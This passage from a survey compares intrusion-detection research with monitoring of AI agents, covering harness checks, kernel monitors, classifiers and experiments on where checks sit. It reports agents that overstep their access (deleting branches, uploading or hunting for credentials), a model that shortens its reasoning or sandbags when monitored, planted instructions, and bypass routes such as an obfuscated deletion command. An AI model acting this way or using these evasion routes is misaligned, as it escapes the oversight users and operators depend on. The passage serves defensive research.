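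The simulated base also had suspiciously little traffic. McHugh calculated that it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days of the 1998 training data, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The evaluators reported false alarms per day, which rise with traffic. McHugh thought that megabit speeds might increase them ten- to a hundredfold, so ten a day could become as many as a thousand. Lippmann and colleagues had themselves warned that the low false alarm rates might reflect the light, steady traffic.

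The mix of attacks was another problem. In 1998 the laboratory used 64 probes and 114 root attacks, although probes are by far the most common attacks on real networks. An overall detection rate computed from this mix predicts little about the detection rate at any real site.

So the false-alarm figures deserve almost no weight, and the percentages in the tables above should not be applied to other networks. The analysis of missed attacks is much more reliable. McHugh accepted that it was largely independent of the background traffic and scoring, and called the explanations for missed attacks encouraging. He had not examined the Solaris audit records in detail and doubted that they were the best host data available, though he conceded that some systems did well with them. The finding about attacks from the keyboard seems reliable, because it depends only on where those attacks leave traces.

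### The best vantage point depends on the attack

Almgren, Jonsson and Lindqvist (2007), in *A Comparison of Alternative Audit Sources for Web Server Attack Detection*, avoided one weakness of the DARPA comparison by holding the detection method fixed. They imagined giving the same signature detector network packets, data from inside the web server, or the host's log of program starts. They reasoned through three attacks but ran none of them, so the study contains no detection rates.

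The first attack exploits phf, a program that came with early web servers and let attackers run their own commands. A network rule that looks for "/phf" in a web address also fires when someone searches a security website for that term. A sensor inside the web server avoids this false alarm because it can check which program the server is about to run. The host's log shows phf starting but may not include the input that makes the request an attack.

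In the second, Microsoft's web server checks whether a request is allowed and then, by mistake, decodes it again into a request for the command interpreter. A sensor inside the server can catch this if it reads the request after the final decoding, but may miss it if it reads the request before then. The host log shows the command interpreter starting, but not how the attacker started it.

The last attack sends the server an overlong request that overwrites part of its memory. The network sensor has an advantage here because it can flag the unusual length. The sensor inside the server has the richest data, but it may miss the attack because the attacker's code can take over before the sensor runs.

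### Giving a network detector the host's data

Network detectors can also misjudge how the receiving host will interpret traffic. Dreger, Kreibich and colleagues addressed this in *Enhancing the Accuracy of Network-based Intrusion Detection with Host-based Context* (2005) by having the host report its own interpretation. They connected the Apache web server to Bro, a network intrusion detection system. For every request, Apache sent Bro the original text, the address as Apache had decoded it, the file it served and whether the request succeeded. Bro applied its usual rules to this report and compared Apache's decoded address with the one it had decoded itself.

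The researchers ran this setup for two weeks on two working servers at the Technical University of Munich, one of which handled 20,000 to 30,000 requests a day. For the first time, Bro could detect attacks inside encrypted sessions, because Apache reported requests after decrypting them. The reports also covered requests whose packets a busy network sensor might have dropped. In a separate performance test, sending a report added roughly 0.3 milliseconds to requests that took about 2 milliseconds.

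Comparing the two decodings was less productive. Most differences came from people checking whether the server would relay their traffic to other sites, and none was relevant to security. In a laboratory test with tools designed to disguise web attacks, Apache and Bro mostly agreed, and the remaining differences did not hide an attack. The study shows that combining the two sources is practical and takes few resources, but it doesn't measure how many more attacks the combination catches.

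Apache only reported facts, while the rules for judging them stayed on the machine running Bro. Administrators could therefore change the rules without touching the web servers, and the servers did little extra work. But the design depends on accurate reports, which an attacker who controls the web server can falsify.

### Sensors inside the program and outside the machine

Zamboni (2001), in the dissertation *Using Internal Sensors for Computer Intrusion Detection*, built detectors into the source code of the OpenBSD operating system and its programs. A detector placed at the line where an attack takes effect can check the program's data directly at that moment, without reconstructing it from a log. Some detectors targeted particular attacks and others targeted general types of attack. In tests, the detectors also caught a significant share of previously unseen attacks. This approach requires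 someone to change and maintain the program's code.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, moved the sensor out of the machine to keep a host sensor's view without its exposure to attack. Their prototype, Livewire, ran the protected system as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The detector ran in the layer that runs the simulation and read the virtual machine's memory from there.

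One of Livewire's checks compared the protected system's own list of running programs with a list the detector built by reading the system's memory. A program that appeared only in the detector's list was probably hidden. This check helps catch the clandestine user described in the 1980 study, who controls the operating system and can falsify its records.

Moving a sensor out of an attacker's reach also made its data harder to interpret, even though almost nothing was missing from the data. The detector receives raw memory and must work out which bytes represent programs, files or connections. Researchers call the distance between this low-level data and its meaning the semantic gap. Livewire bridged the gap with detailed knowledge of how the operating system arranges its memory, so an attacker who alters that arrangement can mislead it.

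### Why anomaly detection was little used

Anomaly detectors did well in many papers, yet by 2010 few organisations relied on them. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, tried to explain why machine learning had succeeded in areas such as product recommendation but made little progress in network intrusion detection.

Part of their answer is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary messages. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, even over short periods, so unusual traffic is often harmless.

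Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop loses very little when it recommends the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may do serious damage. When attacks are as rare as in Axelsson's calculation, even a low error rate can make a detector useless. And if an alert only marks activity as unusual, the analyst still has to find out what happened and whether it broke any rule.

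Sommer and Paxson also blamed the way researchers tested their detectors. Good public data was scarce, and many researchers still used the DARPA recordings and data derived from them, a decade after McHugh's criticism. Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could work, and they recommended choosing a narrow task, specifying which attacks the detector should catch, and examining why it gets particular cases right or wrong. Forrest and colleagues' results fit this advice, since they came from just two programs, sendmail and the printing program lpr, each checked against its own profile.

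### Encryption and the move to the endpoint

Encryption has since hidden much of the content that network sensors used to inspect. Google's *HTTPS by default* (2025) reports that the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has stayed near that level. These figures cover only web browsing, but browsing was the largest part of the traffic that DARPA-era sensors analysed.

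The parts of encrypted traffic that remain readable are still enough to reveal a computer contacting a known criminal server or sending out far more data than usual. Some organisations also decrypt their staff's traffic at a gateway, inspect it and encrypt it again. This lets them see the content, but an intruder at the gateway could read everything too, and some applications refuse to connect through it.

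Organisations now rely much more on endpoint detection and response, which developed from the host sensor. Software on each computer sends records to a central service for analysis, and can often stop a program or disconnect the computer from the network. Keeping the records elsewhere makes them harder to erase, but attackers can still target the sensor itself. The ransomware group RansomHub, for example, gave its affiliates a tool called EDRKillShifter for disabling endpoint products.

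Figures on how victims learn of intrusions suggest that no sensor is close to sufficient. *M-Trends 2025*, a report by the security company Mandiant, covers the intrusions the company investigated in 2024. In 57% of cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. The attacker told them in 14% of all cases, typically through a ransom note, and another party, such as the police or a security company, told them in 43%. The victims found the remaining 43% themselves. Intruders had been inside for a median of 10 days when the victim discovered them and 26 days when an outside party other than the attacker reported them.

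These cases were serious enough for somebody to call in investigators, so they include few attacks that a sensor stopped in the first minute. The split also shows who noticed the attack but doesn't identify the sensor they used, so it can't show whether network or endpoint monitoring works better.

In practice, security teams kept both network and host monitoring and tried to join their records. The dissertation *Security Monitoring and Alert Correlation*, which is typical of this research, matches network connections in real time with the host programs that opened them, so an analyst who starts from a strange connection can find the program responsible. Commercial products now make similar links between endpoint, network and cloud records. Monitoring has shifted towards the host, mostly because of encryption, but network records remain useful where a host sensor is missing or an attacker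 has switched it off.

A ransomware attack described by the security firm S-RM in 2025 shows why that matters. The Akira group had broken into a company's network and tried to run its ransomware on a Windows server, but the endpoint product blocked it. The attackers then found a webcam on the same network. It ran Linux, had known security flaws and had no endpoint sensor. They used the webcam to open the server's shared folders and encrypt the files. The webcam's traffic to the server rose sharply as this happened, but nobody was monitoring it.

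## Which part of an agent corresponds to which part of a computer

A lesson from network or host monitoring applies to part of an agent only if that part resembles its computer counterpart in the way that produced the lesson. In the 1999 tests, host detectors caught root attacks because the Solaris audit records held evidence that never reached the network. That result applies to an agent's tool log, viewed as host monitoring, only if the log also holds evidence unavailable to checks at the edge. Some parts of an agent meet this kind of condition easily, while others barely meet it.

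### Two ways to match the parts

In the common mapping, filters on input and output are the firewall, and the log of the agent's tool calls is the host sensor. Aravind (2026) makes roughly this distinction in *AgentWall*, arguing that existing guardrail systems mostly filter what goes into and comes out of the model, while AgentWall checks actions before they reach a developer's computer. If the mapping holds, filters will miss harm that starts inside the agent, and a monitor on its actions will catch it.

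A rival mapping treats the model as a program running on a computer.

| Part of a computer | Part of an agent | What the match predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Model | It can do harm without any hostile input |
| System call | Tool call | Every effect on the world passes through here, so this is the place to check and block |
| Operating system | Harness | It can refuse a request, and the program cannot get around it |
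| Program's own log | Chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before acting | It explains actions well, but a faulty or hostile program can leave things out |
| Program's memory | Activations, the numbers the model computes internally | It is rich in evidence but hard to interpret |

The two mappings place tool calls differently. The common mapping puts the tool log on the inside, while the rival mapping treats a tool call as a request leaving the program, so a check on tool calls sits at the program's edge.

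The rival mapping, which compares the harness to an operating system, fits better but overstates the harness's control. An operating system handles the system calls of every program on the machine, while a harness handles only the model's tool calls. If a tool call runs a script, the script sends its own requests directly to the real operating system, bypassing the harness. In this respect the harness is closer to a command-line window, which starts programs but doesn't supervise them. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of monitoring tools built into agent software, which a single shell command can escape.

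Security engineers normally treat the operating system as trusted. Because hostile text passes through both the model and the harness, Errico treats both as untrusted and asks for a separate component to check actions. On that view, a standard agent has no part that corresponds to a trusted operating system until someone adds one.

### A tool call is part of the model's output

The common mapping is unclear about what counts as "output". Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, shows a tool call as one block of the model's response, alongside any blocks of text or reasoning. A filter at the model boundary therefore receives every tool call before the harness acts on it, while a filter at the conversation boundary receives none.

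Only the filter at the model boundary would receive the name of the deletion tool in the earlier example of the deleted customer record. So the claim that output filters miss what agents do is true only of the other kind of output filter.

"Inside" is equally ambiguous. A tool call that edits a local file happens inside the conversation boundary, crosses the model boundary and stays within the machine boundary, so two people who agree on every fact about a check on that call can still disagree about whether it is perimeter defence.

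One widely used check fits neither half of the common mapping, because it can block an action like a firewall but judges the action from a record of the session, like a host monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this check, a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may take an action without the user's approval. Users had been accepting 93% of approval requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped paying attention. Reading files and editing files within the project need no check. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a language model along with the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have used this check by default since 14 August 2026.

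### Tool calls have no fixed meaning

System calls come from a fixed list, and each has a defined effect. For example, Linux's "unlink" call removes a file's name from a folder, no matter which program makes the call. This regularity let Forrest and colleagues build a useful profile from the order of calls alone. An agent's tools, by contrast, can do many different things. A tool that runs commands accepts any program the model can write, and a tool that sends email accepts any text, so you can't tell much from the tool's name about what a call will do.

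Rules that match text can miss dangerous commands and can also be too strict with others. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the name of the deletion program in a variable and then uses the variable to wipe the disk. A rule that looks for "rm -rf" does not match it. Aravind ran into the opposite error with AgentWall, which made the intended decision on 13 of 14 test actions but refused outright to delete the folder /tmp/test when it should have asked the user. A rule against wiping the whole disk, written "/", had matched because the folder's path also begins with "/".

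A monitor can work out what a command does before judging it. Yang's software undoes nine kinds of disguise and then applies its rules. It correctly judged about 93% of disguised commands, but Yang had patched the rules before this test and doesn't present the figure as a result on unseen cases. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge the real effect of an action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the program as well as the command that starts it.

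Monitoring the kernel is another answer to disguised commands, because the deletions reach it as the same few system calls however the agent spells the command. But system calls don't show why the agent made them, which is the semantic gap again. Zheng and colleagues imagine an agent that is reorganising some code when a planted instruction makes it insert a backdoor. The tool log might contain a successful call to run a script, and the kernel log a shell program writing to a file, neither of which looks like an attack.

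AgentSight is designed to close the gap by joining the two records. It copies the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's own machine, where they are still unencrypted, and records the programs and files that follow. It then links the two records by checking which program started which, whether events occurred within half a second of each other, and whether the same names appear in both. In one staged attack, hidden text on a web page made an agent send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and a second language model classified them as an attack. This demonstration did not measure the false-alarm rate.

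Designers can also avoid the problem by giving the agent narrower tools. A tool that changes one customer's phone number has nearly as fixed a meaning as a system call. Narrow tools suit a customer service agent much better than a coding agent, which can do little without a shell.

### Normal behaviour depends on the task

Sendmail does one job, whereas a general agent's work changes from request to request. Zheng and colleagues add that agents write new code during a run and start programs that nobody listed beforehand. A profile broad enough to cover all of an agent's legitimate work probably also covers much of what an attacker would want to do.

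This objection is weaker for agents with one narrow job. An agent that only processes invoices may well follow regular patterns. Even a coding agent may use the same few accounts and servers from day to day, so a profile of those could be useful although a profile of its commands is not.

For a general agent, a monitor can compare actions with the user's request instead of with past behaviour. Errico suggests measuring how far each action has drifted from the request. Software would turn both into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and respond once the accumulated distance passed a threshold. The specification contains no test of this idea, and there is reason to doubt it, because an action's similarity in topic to the request doesn't show whether the action is permitted. A confidential strategy document about a client may be very close in topic to "prepare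 for my meeting with this client" even if the agent isn't allowed to open it. Installing a compiler looks remote from "fix the login page", but the task may require it.

Anthropic's classifier directly checks whether the user authorised an action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to tidy up some branches (separate lines of work in a code project) does not authorise deleting a batch of them. This is a sensible replacement for a profile, though the classifier must then judge what a person meant instead of answering a statistical question.

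### An erring agent is more like an insider

Most intrusion detection looks for unauthorized users, but an agent that makes a mistake has usually been given its access. Errico writes that firewalls protect the perimeter, while agents operate inside it with legitimate credentials. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user didn't intend.

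Errico's example of "intent drift" has no attacker either. A user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the account, searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, looks into the competitor, and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step plausibly follows from the one before.

The 1980 study's ranking of insiders fits these cases well. An agent that drifts into the strategy documents resembles the legitimate user who misuses their own access, and its record may look ordinary. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens it could use. That agent is closer to the masquerader, because if it had used someone else's token, the activity would have appeared under that person's name and might have looked odd there. An agent that switched off its own logging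 would correspond to the clandestine user.

Someone can also trick an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Security researchers have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. Errico imagines a database error message that recommends deleting a damaged table and states that the system will recreate it. An agent that follows this advice uses valid credentials for an action it is allowed to take.

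Intrusion detection research has included insiders from the beginning, so the objection still leaves agents within the field, though it places them under one of its hardest problems.

In some ways agents are easier to control than employees, because a company can subject them to measures that few employees would tolerate. It can record every tool call, hold an action until a check has finished, and issue a credential that works for a single operation, as Errico recommends. Agents often have far more access than they need, such as a calendar tool with administrator rights over a company's entire workspace. Reducing that access limits the damage even when detection fails.

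An agent's authority is harder to determine, though. An employee's duties change slowly, whereas an agent's permissions can change with every message, and users rarely spell them out. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it let 17% through. It also blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a set of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The sample of overeager actions is small, but the misses suggest that recognising a dangerous action is easier than deciding whether somebody authorised it.

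Delegation makes the question harder because one agent's instruction to another sits where a user's message would normally be. A monitor that covers only the second agent will treat the task as authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handover, while the user's request is still in the record.

### The monitored party can take the monitor into account

Unlike an ordinary program such as sendmail, a language model might write its log differently because somebody has started to read it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, rather than about the task itself. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*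 quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation, telling the model about a monitor on its chain of thought could make it shorten that text disproportionately.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get certain kinds of sabotage past the company's internal monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade, so it shows the model's ability to evade rather than how often it would try. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the model's reasoning and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

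Intrusion detection has always had to deal with human intruders who know about sensors and work around them. The comparison between these intruders and AI agents holds up well for actions. A thief who wants a file must open it, and that requires a system call, although the thief may disguise its purpose or attack the sensor. Reasoning is different because a model can often leave a plan out of its chain of thought and still carry it out. Evidence of a step that the harm requires is therefore much more reliable than evidence that only tends to accompany the harm. Later experiments measure how accurate monitors of reasoning are in practice.

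### A monitor that is a language model can be talked round

Attackers can evade a signature or overload the software that checks for it, but they cannot persuade the software. A language model used as a monitor, however, may follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge, or accept the agent's excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier.

Anthropic addresses this by withholding most of the persuasive text from its classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls, but not the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to tool calls, or tool results. Planted instructions usually arrive through tool results. If a file contains an instruction to post secret keys to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to post the keys, which should be enough to block the call.

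Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on the test of overeager actions, so a fuller record doesn't always give better monitoring. This doesn't contradict Ray's result, which concerns the best possible rule and not a real classifier. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

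If the agent cancels a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the shortened record doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The record can also still contain some persuasive text, because a command may include comments and a user may paste in a hostile document. AgentSight instead gives its second model the linked text and events together, which supplies more context and presumably more opportunities for manipulation.

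### The provider and the deployer hold different records

A company that installs host sensors usually controls the machine, its programs and its logs. Control of an agent is often split between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The provider runs the model and has access to its activations and full reasoning. The deployer has the tools and the machines they run on.

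Deployers get little of a model's reasoning, according to developers' guides from the three large providers. The table draws on Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Provider and models | Reasoning returned by default | Reasoning returned on request | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | Summary written by a different model | Encrypted copy |
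| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | None | Summary | Encrypted copy, if the developer asks for it |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | Summary, which may be empty | Encrypted copy |

The encrypted copies let the deployer's software return the reasoning to the provider at the next step, so the model can continue from it. A deployer may therefore store an agent's complete reasoning without being able to read it. AgentSight's method doesn't help, because it removes only the connection's encryption, not the provider's separate encryption of the reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse.

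Deployers used to see more of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's older guide *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while users of the Claude 4 models received summaries and had to contact the sales team for anything more. Google made a similar change to Gemini, and VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports developers' objections. Models with downloadable weights are the main exception to these limits. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, notes that the company's gpt-oss model gives full access to its reasoning. A deployer that runs such a model on its own hardware can also record the activations.

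Providers have begun to monitor the records they hold. OpenAI, for example, monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. A provider's monitor can have access to the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text the tools return. In the earlier example of the stolen cloud credentials, however, the tool returned only "build ok", so the provider would have no trace of the theft, although the deployer's kernel sensor could record it. When an agent deletes logs to hide a mistake, the deployer has a record of an ordinary deletion, but the provider may have the reason for it in the chain of thought.

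Neither party can join the two records without the other's help, but a provider that runs its own agents on its own machines can join them by itself. OpenAI monitors complete runs, including the reasoning, when it uses Astra internally, and alerts staff who can stop the work.

Customers are in the weakest position when the agent runs entirely on the vendor's computers, because they can't install their own sensors there. Errico's remedy is a hook, a point in the vendor's software that sends each proposed action to the customer's policy service and waits for a decision before the action is carried out. The customer still has to trust that the vendor put the hook on every path to a tool.

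### What kernel events cannot settle

Some engineers would like to avoid these difficulties by watching the kernel, which the agent's software can't easily bypass. Errico argues in the AARM specification that kernel events alone are not enough. The argument starts from four kinds of action:

- An organisation forbids some actions in all circumstances, such as deleting its main database.
- It normally allows others but should block them in certain contexts. Sending email is fine until the agent has just read customers' personal data and is writing to an outsider.
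- It normally blocks others but should allow them when the user has clearly asked, as with deleting test data.
- Some actions have to wait because the context is unclear, such as a change of passwords outside the usual maintenance period.

A kernel sensor can enforce the first kind with fixed rules on files, addresses and programs. The others depend on what the user asked for and what the agent has done so far. System calls don't include the user's request, so two runs with opposite instructions can produce identical kernel events. AARM therefore does not let a product claim conformance based on kernel monitoring alone. It recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop behind a check that has this context.

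This applies the projection argument to one sensor, and the argument is sound for the user's request, but Errico goes too far in applying it to the agent's earlier actions. In the specification, Errico rates kernel monitoring as weak at detecting that an agent sent data out after reading a sensitive file, because this needs information from the application. But a kernel sensor can enforce a rule like Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file. Such a rule would block some legitimate connections, but it doesn't need the application's help. AARM is also a design document, and its ratings of the monitoring positions are Errico's judgement, not measurements.

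What a monitor records matters more than the technology it uses. Kernel monitors on Linux commonly use eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the kernel. AgentSight also uses eBPF, but it attaches to the encryption library that the agent's software calls as well, so it can obtain the text of requests, which system calls don't contain. "Host monitoring" of an agent can therefore mean a list of opened files or a nearly complete record of the conversation, depending on where the sensor is on the host.

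| Idea from computer security | How it fares with agents |
|---|---|
| **Carries over** | |
| A detector cannot use evidence that its record lacks | Holds for every boundary and every kind of monitor |
| Fixed rules can block what is never acceptable | Works best where the rule applies to the effect and not to the wording |
| Records should be out of the monitored party's reach | Matters at least as much, since an agent may have access to its own logs |
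| **Carries over with changes** | |
| System calls are the place to check a program | Tool calls serve this purpose only until one of them starts another program |
| Anomaly detectors compare behaviour with the past | For general agents, the user's request is a better standard than past behaviour |
| Insider monitoring looks for misuse of legitimate access | Permissions change with each request and are often unstated |
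| A program's log helps explain its actions | The chain of thought may help too, but the model can leave out what matters |
| **Does not carry over** | |
| The owner of the machine can inspect everything on it | The provider often holds the reasoning and the deployer the machine records |
| A detector does not obey the data it checks | A language model used as a monitor may do so |
| "Inside" and "outside" refer to one boundary | A single tool call can be inside one boundary while crossing another |

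## Experiments on where the monitor sits

A check on an agent's actions covers only the actions that pass through it, so its usefulness depends a good deal on how many routes bypass it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect and eight placements for a check, ranging from no check at all to one in the kernel. They worked out which routes each placement covers, then tested part of this analysis on real products.

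### Fifteen routes and eight placements

Some of the routes go through a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to the agent. The harness may contact it over the web protocol HTTP or through a channel on the same machine. Other routes need no tool server. For instance, the harness can start a program that opens its own internet connection, or use the machine's scheduler to run a job at midnight.

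Three of the eight placements use a gateway, which checks requests on their way from the harness to tool servers. The basic gateway handles only HTTP requests. A stricter version also blocks every other outgoing connection, and the strictest also handles requests to local tool servers. Three more placements are inside the harness: its own permission checks, those checks with a gateway in front, and a policy engine that runs before each action. The last two are the kernel and "no check". The table omits the middle gateway and merges the three harness placements, which cover the same routes.

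| Route | Basic gateway | Strictest gateway | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only changes the harness's own memory | No | No | Yes | No |
| File or network operation by the harness itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program that the harness starts | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Direct internet connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | No | No | No | Yes |
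| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through a pipe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a local tool server through another channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Handing work to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job left with a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
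| Background program that outlives the tool call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| Other request to a tool server, such as fetching a document | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

"Depends" means the answer varies with how a company has set up its system. Excluding those entries, the basic gateway checks one route, the strictest gateway three, the harness five and the kernel 13. Five routes bypass every check above the kernel. Putting a gateway in front of the harness's own checks therefore gives more detail about the same calls but checks no additional routes.

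One of the five routes is debatable. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of operations by the harness itself. Those operations begin with a tool call, so a harness could check the call before touching the file. On that reading, only four routes escape such a check.

The "Blocked" entry is also relevant to the firewall analogy. A rule against outgoing connections is a crude, static firewall at the machine boundary, but it closes a route that all the harness checks miss.

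### What the products covered in practice

The researchers replayed a fixed list of 15 actions through a real harness, with no model choosing them. A separate kernel sensor called Tracee recorded what happened on the machine. The researchers compared its record with each product's decision log and classified every action as checked, bypassed or prevented. Before each run, the product had to refuse a forbidden test action, because a product that hadn't finished starting would have looked like one with poor coverage.

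Seven of the actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. The harness's permission checks and a gateway in front of them together examined all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions, as the analysis predicted.

The researchers tested a kernel tool called ActPlane, and it did much worse than the table would suggest. It, too, checked only seven of the 15 actions. It allowed six and, for the seventh, killed the program as it started. The eight it missed were the seven tool calls and a message sent over UDP, a network protocol that its sensors did not fully cover. A kernel tool receives only events that its developers have installed a hook for, and ActPlane had no hook that covered the tool calls. It also failed to load on two of the Linux versions the researchers tried.

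On this workload, the kernel tool and the harness checks covered the same number of actions, but almost entirely different ones. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15, though nobody ran them together. The kernel may well be the best single place for a check, but a buyer who chooses a product for that reason still has to find out which hooks it has.

These tests covered only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table is still untested analysis. "Checked" is also a weak standard, because it means only that an action passed through a point where some policy applied. A gateway that allows everything would get the same score as one with excellent rules.

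### Where deployed products sit

Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing systems by placement, mostly from their documentation. The table gives examples.

| Placement | Routes checked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Basic gateway | 1 | Envoy AI Gateway, Portkey, Microsoft Foundry |
| Gateway, other outgoing connections blocked | 1, and 1 blocked | agentgateway in a stricter configuration |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3, and 1 blocked | Docker MCP Gateway |
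| Harness's permission checks | 5 | Claude Code, Gemini CLI |
| Permission checks with a gateway in front | 5 | Claude Code behind a gateway |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall |
| Kernel | 13 | ActPlane |

Products cluster at the narrow end, with twelve gateway products and two Microsoft cloud services in the basic placement. ActPlane was the only tool the researchers found that makes policy decisions in the kernel. Cost is probably part of the reason, because a kernel tool has to run on the same machine as the agent and a gateway does not. The list doesn't show how many people use each product, and a popular coding agent with its own permission checks could easily cover more people's work than a dozen gateways.

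### The same rules at the tool call and in the kernel

Coverage doesn't measure how many violations a check would catch. *ActPlane* tested this with 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent wrote two traces that followed it and three that broke it, for a total of 76 compliant traces and 114 violations.

The three violations of each rule differed in how openly the agent broke it. For example, in a direct violation of a rule against committing untested code, the agent calls the commit command. In a script violation, it writes a script that contains the command and runs the script later. In a hidden violation, the command is in a supporting file, and the agent triggers it with a step that looks harmless.

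The researchers replayed every trace under five systems and let an agent continue for up to five more steps to see whether it would correct itself. Three of the systems checked tool calls. One, a prompt filter, used a language model to allow or block each call. Another matched calls against text patterns. The third, FIDES, labeled data and tracked the labels from one tool call to the next. The other two systems were ActPlane and a version of ActPlane that blocked actions without explaining why.

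ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, and the three tool-call systems detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call systems detected almost none of the hidden ones, because the forbidden act happened inside a program that the tool call had started.

| System | Violations after which the agent complied (of 114) | Compliant traces wrongly disrupted (of 76) |
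|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The size of the gap depends on the mix of violations, which the ActPlane team chose. Two thirds of the violations used an indirect route, and all 38 rules came from a pool that the kernel could enforce. If most real violations are direct, the gap will be much smaller. The experiment is better evidence for the narrower claim that checks on tool calls miss what happens inside the programs those calls start.

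It also doesn't show that every monitor at the model boundary would fail. The prompt filter judged one call at a time. In the script violations, the agent wrote the forbidden command itself, some steps before running it. A monitor that checked the whole trace could have connected the two steps, but the researchers didn't test one.

Explanations mattered nearly as much as detection. Without them, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent complied in only 31.4% of those cases. When the error message explained the problem, for example by saying that the tests had to be run first, the agent complied in 97.7%. The table's middle column therefore reflects the quality of the error messages as well as the position of the check.

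The false alarms are less reassuring, since ActPlane disrupted 18 of the 76 compliant traces (24%). Some of those traces deliberately resembled violations, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower, but even a small fraction of that rate would overwhelm reviewers at the volumes in Axelsson's calculation. The researchers attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that an AI translator had written too broadly. Broad rules can't be the only cause, because the version without explanations ran on the same engine, presumably with the same rules, and disrupted only one compliant trace.

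Rules that were too narrow caused misses. After the translator revised its rules once using the evidence from each missed case, detection rose to 94.7%. That figure is for the traces the translator had just learned from, so the rate on new violations would probably be lower.

ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded, and a Linux kernel build by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in these measurements, so they don't include the overhead of handling a violation.

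### What the kernel check missed

The same team also ran ActPlane on 361 tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a test made up of office and personal-assistant tasks that involve an unsafe act, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. A language model read each task description in advance and wrote rules for it. The agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 with it.

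The test was favourable in one respect, because the rule-writer worked from descriptions that often included the dangerous file or command, whereas a real user's request may give no hint of what will go wrong. For 58 tasks the description included nothing the kernel could watch for, so the rule-writer produced no rule. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

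The 28 remaining failures were of three kinds:

- In some tasks the harm was a message. Sending it left nothing in the kernel's records to distinguish it from any other message.
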